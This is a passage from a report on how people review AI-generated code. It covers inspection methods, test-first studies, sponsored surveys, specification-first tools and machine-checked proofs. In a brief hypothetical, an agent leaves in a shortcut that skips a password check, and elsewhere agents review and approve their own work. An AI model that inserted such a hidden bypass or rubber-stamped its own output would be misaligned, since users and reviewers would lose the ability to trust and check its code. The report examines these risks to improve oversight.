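Perspective-based teams found a larger share of the defects than checklist teams in all three runs of the study. The published statistics imply differences of about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points. The evidence was weakest in the second run (p = 0.10), but the combined result was very unlikely to be due to chance. Perspective-based teams also spent less time per defect, even though their members took longer to inspect the code in two of the runs. Still, 34 of the 60 developers found the checklist easiest to use, and only 11 chose perspective-based reading.

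It is unclear how much the tests contributed to the perspective-based teams' advantage. The two people in each of those teams had different jobs, whereas both members of a checklist team answered the same questions. The advantage could have come from drafting tests, writing descriptions, or looking at the code in two different ways. Comparing individual testers with individual checklist readers on the same code would more fairly measure the effect of drafting tests.

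Other experiments have been less favorable. In *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues had 59 students in Osaka inspect design diagrams in 2001. Individuals using perspectives found 69% of the defects and those using a checklist found 70%, but when the researchers combined individual results into teams of three, the checklist teams did better. Part of the reason may be that checklist readers examined every diagram, while perspective readers saw only those relevant to their role. The roles were user, designer and implementer, so the experiment didn't examine drafting tests, but it does show that giving people different perspectives isn't always an advantage.

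Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, combined the available experiments and found no clear benefit for teams. On requirements documents, perspective-based teams did better than teams with no particular method but worse than teams with checklists. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias. The favorable studies at NASA and Bosch share an author, Laitenberger, so they are not fully independent.

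A reviewer with no method would therefore probably gain something by reading as a tester, but it is much less certain that one with a good checklist would gain anything by switching. Reviewers can also combine the two methods, because drafting a test for a checklist rule forces them to decide exactly what the rule requires.

### Writing code test-first

Experiments on test-driven development measure how good a program is when its author writes the tests first, while inspection experiments measure how many faults someone finds in an existing program. Writing tests first could improve the program without helping anyone find more faults, or the reverse, so neither kind of result can substitute for the other.

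Wilkerson, Nunamaker and Mercer (2012) studied test-driven development and code inspection in one experiment. Third- and fourth-year computer science students all completed the same programming assignment. One group used test-driven development, one used code inspection, one used both and one used neither. The researchers compared the number of defects and the cost of the work. *Comparing the Defect Reduction Benefits of Code Inspection and Test-Driven Development* (Wilson, 2011) reviewed the study before it appeared in print.

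Inspection reduced defects more than test-driven development did, but cost more. Test-driven development was no better than ordinary programming. Wilson, who teaches the method and feels that it improves his own programming, was unsure how to interpret this and wondered whether researchers were measuring the wrong thing.

In this experiment, writing tests first was a poor replacement for inspection. Expectations-first review combines both, so the group that did both is the closest comparison. But even those students were testing programs they had written themselves.

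Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger comparison in *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*, with 12 experiments at four companies and eight universities. The 411 participants had two and a half hours to write each small program, such as a bowling score calculator. The researchers measured quality as the percentage of their own hidden tests that the program passed, using 48 tests for one of the two main tasks and 52 for the other.

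The comparison isolated the order of the work unusually well because both methods divided the task into small pieces and finished one at a time. People wrote each piece's test before its code in test-driven development and after it in the alternative. Programs scored slightly higher when the code was written first, but the difference was not significant. Professionals' scores fell more than students' did when they wrote tests first, perhaps because professionals had stronger habits to overcome.

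Earlier research had seemed much more favorable to test-driven development. Santos and colleagues collected 36 studies, most of which found that it improved quality, with results ranging from 39% worse to 267% better. But most of those studies compared it with writing the whole system before testing any of it, so an improvement could have come from working in small steps, testing throughout the project, or writing each test before the code. The benefit disappeared when both groups worked in small steps.

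All 411 people were new to test-driven development, and the studies that favored it most tended to last for months or years. It may take that long to learn the method well. In the company experiments, everyone wrote code before tests on the first day and tests before code on the last, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The researchers found no sign that the order had changed the results.

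These findings agree with the small trial in which an agent's programs were no better when it was told to write tests first. In both that trial and the experiments with programmers, whoever wrote the tests also wrote the code, with the same understanding of the task. Neither measured how much it helps to have the tests written by a reviewer, who brings a separate understanding of the task.

### What changes when an AI writes the code

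The effects of position should carry over to AI-written code, because they depend on the reader's attention and not on who wrote the program. They may be larger, since Fregnan and colleagues used only five files of about 50 lines each and agents can produce far longer changes. This is another reason for reviewers to open the riskiest files first.

Reviewing the tests first could also be more useful when an agent has written them, since people may accept a change largely because its tests pass. Reviewers in the 2019 experiment found 40% of the bugs in tests when they reviewed the tests first and 17% when they didn't. They may find a smaller share of the bugs in an agent's tests, however, because those tests can share a misunderstanding with the code, as they did in the prize draw.

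Drafting tests to check the requirements needs the least adjustment for AI-generated code, because people can do it before any code is written. It might help more than it did at NASA, where the requirements documents ran to 16 pages or more. An agent's instructions may be a single sentence, which leaves many more questions for a tester to uncover. When the testers at Bosch checked finished code, they compared their results with a specification that the researchers treated as free of defects. But a reviewer who has only a one-line request must first work out the specification, and may get it wrong.

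The older methods are also far too slow for a team to inspect more than a small part of the code that agents produce. Developers at Bosch spent roughly two to three hours on each program of a few hundred lines, and Winkler's students spent about nine hours on a small system and its documents.

Modern reviewers save time by running their tests, whereas the testers at Bosch had to work through the code by hand. But someone who traces an input through a program has to read every line it reaches, and may notice faults that the test wasn't meant to find. A reviewer who just sees the test pass has no such reason to read the code. People who only run their tests might therefore improve less than the testers at Bosch did.

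Participants in the experiments by Spadini, Fregnan and Winkler worked alone and had no author to question, so the lack of a human author makes less difference to these results than it might seem. Having a human author matters more in everyday work, because a reviewer who is unsure whether level-2 customers should get a discount can normally ask the programmer, who may remember a conversation with the sales department. An agent may only repeat its interpretation of the request, so the reviewer needs to ask the person who requested the change. The reviewer will know to do so only after noticing that the request left the question open.

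## What working teams do: surveys, specification-first tools and formal proofs

In one survey, most respondents said developers review AI-generated code before merging it, but far fewer were very confident they understood it. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished the survey. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

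In the same survey, 47% said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code the agents had written themselves. This fits with the 82% figure, because a change can get both kinds of review. But an agent can repeat its own misunderstanding when it reviews the code, so its approval adds little to what a person already knows.

Kerner reports a survey in which 45% of respondents said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 67% said proposed changes had grown larger. Review had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%. Reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny, according to 68% of respondents, which makes it hard to save detailed expectations for the riskiest code. The figures Kerner reports don't show how many reviewers decide what a change should do before they open it.

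### What self-reports can show

Other companies have sponsored similar surveys, and each identified a problem closely related to its own product. *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one by LocalStack, and *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (InfoQ, 2026) describes one for Undo. Sauce Labs (2026) surveyed 400 American executives and engineering leaders. *You can't verify all the AI-generated code* (LeadDev, 2026) covers Sonar's survey of more than 1,100 developers.

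| Sponsor | What it sells | Difficulty it emphasized |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | AI code review | Too little capacity for review |
| LocalStack | Cloud environments for testing | Testing and validation |
| Undo | Tools for tracing the causes of bugs | Debugging and understanding code |
| Sauce Labs | Software testing | Testing systems built for a slower pace |
| Sonar | Code verification | A "verification gap" |

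These surveys could all be partly right, since faster coding puts pressure on every later step. But a sponsor can influence the questions and which results get attention, so the surveys are poor evidence about which step causes the most trouble.

Self-reports are better evidence of what people believe and worry about. In Sonar's survey, 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% said they always checked it. Answers also depend on the respondent's job. In LocalStack's survey, where 54% of people said they encountered more bugs in AI-generated code, developers were more concerned about bugs than managers were.

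Surveys can't measure how many faults reviewers miss, because a person who accepts faulty code usually doesn't know it at the time. A company could find out later by recording which defects reached its customers. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organizations did this, while 30% said theirs tracked how many tokens their AI tools used.

Questions about incidents have a similar weakness. Sauce Labs reports that 80% of organizations had traced a production incident to AI-generated code, 17% had done so more than once, and 19% never had. If incidents occurred at random and 19% of organizations had none, about half should have had more than one, and differences between organizations would make that share even higher. Respondents may have been thinking of one memorable incident, or teams may have become more careful after the first. Either way, the survey doesn't compare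 incidents with the number of changes or with incidents caused by human-written code, so the 80% isn't a failure rate.

Records of actual reviews don't rely on people's memory. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that the code had more faults or that reviewers were more demanding, so the analysis doesn't show how many faults got through either.

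The same paper surveyed 239 practitioners about what makes an AI-written change worth reviewing. They wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence beyond the automated tests, and a person who would take responsibility for the code. However, the agent may have written the reason that reviewers read.

### How specification-first tools divide the work

Some tools now put a written specification before the code. GitHub's Spec Kit, a free toolkit released in September 2025, works with many coding agents, while Amazon's Kiro is a programming environment with its own agent. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) and Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* describe much the same sequence.

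| Stage | What the person does | What the AI writes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Describes the goal, then corrects and confirms the draft | A detailed specification |
| Design | Sets or reviews technical choices | A technical plan |
| Tasks | Adjusts the list | Small pieces of work in order |
| Code | Reviews the changes | The code and its tests |

With specification-first tools, the person typically writes a few sentences and the AI writes the specification. GitHub tells users, "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." Kiro writes each requirement in the form "WHEN [something happens] THE SYSTEM SHALL [respond in a certain way]." It asks the person to look for missing cases and confirm the requirements before it drafts a design.

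How useful the approval step is depends on the user. In a Kiro tutorial, a user who has read the design can give detailed feedback or just type "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). For features that developers already understand well, Kiro also offers a "Quick Spec" that produces the requirements, design and tasks without stopping for approval.

Spec Kit has a checklist for requirements quality. According to GitHub's *Quick Start Guide*, if any box is unchecked, the tool prompts the user before it starts coding. But the commands that draft and clarify the specification also maintain the built-in checklist, so a checked box may only reflect the AI's assessment of its own draft. Reviewers control any checklists they add themselves. After the agent has written the code, another command compares it with the specification and adds tasks for whatever is missing.

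### Whether approval is an independent judgment

Approving a specification before any code exists protects a person from anchoring on the code, but they can still anchor on the AI's draft of the specification. For example, one of Kiro's sample requirements is that the system must display "Email already registered" when someone tries to register with an email address already in use. The requirement is clear, easy to test and helpful to a customer who forgot they had an account. But it also lets anyone find out whether an address has an account, which was one of the leaks that the expectations for a password-reset link ruled out.

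Many websites accept this leak for convenience, so the requirement isn't necessarily wrong, but somebody should make that choice deliberately. A reviewer who only asks whether the draft is clear and complete could easily approve it, but one who had already written "the site must not reveal who has an account" would see the conflict.

Once a person has approved a mistaken requirement, the code and tests derived from it tend to repeat the mistake. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* explains that the tool turns its requirements into property-based tests and runs them on the generated code. It also warns that a property that is too weak or states the wrong rule can pass while the program misbehaves.

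Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* describes an automatic check for contradictions, ambiguities and gaps across the whole set of requirements. This should help people notice when two sensible requirements can't both be met, which they find hard. But consistent requirements can still describe something nobody wants.

In the TiCoder experiment, people who judged two proposed tests usually went on to choose the right program, which gives some reason for optimism about approval. But those tests were short questions about single inputs, while users of specification-first tools have to approve whole documents, and GitHub concedes that "reading walls of text can be tedious". Approval would be more independent if the person wrote a short list of cases before opening the draft, then looked for differences between the two. No published experiment appears to have compared this with reading the draft straight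 away.

### Missing field data

GitHub and Amazon describe these workflows without giving figures on defects, rework or time. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* cites research linking vague instructions to drops in accuracy, sometimes of more than 20%. This supports the claim that better specifications help the model, but it doesn't show that they help a person find the model's mistakes. GitHub reports that more than 96,000 people have starred Spec Kit, but people can star a project to bookmark it without ever using it.

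The available field data do not measure the effect of writing specifications first. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites measurements of 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams by Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, code churn, the amount of code soon rewritten or deleted, rose by 861%. This suggests a lot of rework, but the measurements compare levels of AI use, so they do not show whether teams that wrote specifications first had less of it.

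AAIF, an industry group for AI agents, describes a team at the company A Place for Mom that planned its agents' work in a structured way and put each change through ten stages of AI review. In ten months, the team merged 2,822 of 3,478 proposed changes, or 81%. A high merge rate could mean that the code was good or that the reviews were lenient. There was also no similar team working without the planning to compare it with.

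No independent field study appears to compare defects, rework and time with and without specification-first tools. A company could run one by randomly choosing which changes start with a written specification. It would need to count the defects that reached users, the code that developers rewrote within a few months, and the total hours worked, including time spent on the specifications.

### Whether anyone should read the code

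As the volume of code has grown, some developers have stopped reading it. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) describes adopting the rule "I will not read a line of this code" after years of reviewing by hand. Martin writes the requirements, has agents write the code and tests, and then tries the finished program as a customer would. The requirements for a live football score service include scores that match what is happening on the field, no passwords in the logs, and replies within 200 milliseconds.

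Other AI models review each change, with one given only the diff, one the whole project, and one only the specification. Martin accepts that they can all agree on something wrong if the specification is wrong, so humans remain responsible for the requirements.

The best argument for this approach is that people have limited attention, and reading code was never a reliable way to use it. In the 2024 experiment, developers reviewing short programs on their own reported only half of the planted problems, and most respondents to the LeadDev survey didn't follow every detail of the code. Longer code takes longer to read, but a requirement such as "no passwords in the logs" stays the same length. Developers may therefore find more problems in an hour of working on requirements and trying the program than in an hour of skimming a thousand lines.

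In Martin's method, a person still decides what the program is for, which is the part of expectations-first review that makes a judgment independent. But Martin doesn't read the agents' tests line by line either, so if an agent misreads a requirement and writes a test that fits the misreading, only the hands-on trial or another model is likely to reveal the mistake.

Those who would still read code argue, equally well, that tests show only what someone thought to look for. Suppose an agent leaves in a shortcut that skips the password check for one eight-letter account name. A million tests with random eight-letter names would have about one chance in 200,000 of trying that name. Someone who read the line containing the shortcut would see the name and ask why it was there.

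A tool that marks code the tests never ran would usually reveal the shortcut. A team could then read only the marked code, but it would miss additions that run every time, like the payment log in `allocate`.

Reading code also helps people understand the program, which tests alone don't do. SRLabs, a security consultancy, argues that AI-written business logic often lacks a clear explanation of intent that someone takes responsibility for, so reviewers have to work out what a change is for before they can judge whether it is safe. SRLabs is particularly concerned about code that moves money or controls approvals. Martin concedes that review was how people learned the code and kept up with their colleagues' work, and that teams that drop it need to replace those benefits.

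Some of the disagreement comes from differing circumstances. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, observes that developers working alone rely on automation to keep up, while teams also use review to share knowledge and responsibility. Martin describes a personal practice and presents it as giving up some reliability for speed. A developer can accept that for a hobby project that shows football scores, where an error can be fixed the next day, but a bank's customers haven't agreed to less reliable software.

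CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most low-risk changes to the company's own code go out without human review. Gill would send a change that affects payments, access rules or database structure to an engineer who owns that part of the product. The company also counts the defects each engineer introduces, and anyone who sends out risky changes without asking for review loses the right to skip review until their record improves. This policy depends on recording escaped defects, which most organizations in the survey didn't report doing.

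Nobody seems to have tested whether people find more faults in agents' code by reading it for an hour or by spending that hour writing tests. The railway experiment described earlier suggests that people who do only one will miss some faults they could easily find by doing the other.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

Machine-checked proof can establish a program's behavior without anyone reading the code or choosing test inputs. Someone writes a formal specification, which states in logic what must be true of the program. A person or an AI then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a separate program checks every step. If the checker is sound, it rejects any mistaken proof, so it doesn't matter much who wrote the proof.

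The second faulty version of `allocate`, version B, shows the difference from testing. If its rounded-down shares add up to *S*, the last person receives an additional total − *S*, and the new sum is

*S* + (total − *S*) = total

The proof covers every valid input, whereas a property-based test would try perhaps 100. The proof is sound, but version B still splits 200 cents three ways as 66, 66 and 68, because the specification required only that the shares add up to the total.

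Adding the other two properties would rule out version B, since nobody can prove a false statement. But a program could meet all three and still give a cent to someone with a weight of zero, as version B did. For example, it could hand out the leftover cents one at a time, starting from the end of the list. All three properties would hold because there are always fewer leftover cents than people, so nobody gets more than one. The proof can't expose this mistake until someone adds the rule that a weight of zero means a share of zero.

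Proofs used to take too much work for most software. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with a partner company, Theorem. Claude first had to repair bugs in some libraries, because a property can't be proved for code that violates it.

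Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is far stronger than passing many tests, because it covers every input within the limit. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or other programs built from the library. Nor does it show that the library returns the right answers. An equivalent proof for `allocate` would show that it never crashes, which could be true of both faulty versions.

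A rule against memory errors is also unusually easy to specify, since it means the same thing in almost every program, whatever the program is for. A requirement like "split the payment fairly" depends on what the requester means by "fairly", so someone still has to define it even if an AI can write the proofs quickly.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything around the proved code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct. The bugs arose where those assumptions were wrong, including in the specifications.

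### How well people judge formal specifications

A machine-checked proof shows that code meets its specification, so a reviewer only has to judge whether the specification describes what people want. Research suggests this is difficult. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge whether sets of formal rules for a simulated game of capture the flag would keep a player out of danger and let it complete its task. Participants were right 45% of the time on average.

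Participants tended to approve the rules, so they did better on specifications that worked than on those that didn't. They were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is troubling for anyone who approves specifications, because accepting a bad one is more dangerous than rejecting a good one. However, the rules were written in a notation for events over time, which is much harder to read than "the shares add up to the total".

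Simple rules can have gaps too, as the students' sorting checks and Lahiri's two rules for the prize draw did. Concrete cases make such gaps easier to see, and an AI can help by searching for strange results that the specification would allow. Most people would see that a rule was missing if they were shown that 101 cents could be split by weights of 1, 1 and 0 into 50, 50 and 1, even if they couldn't read the logic.
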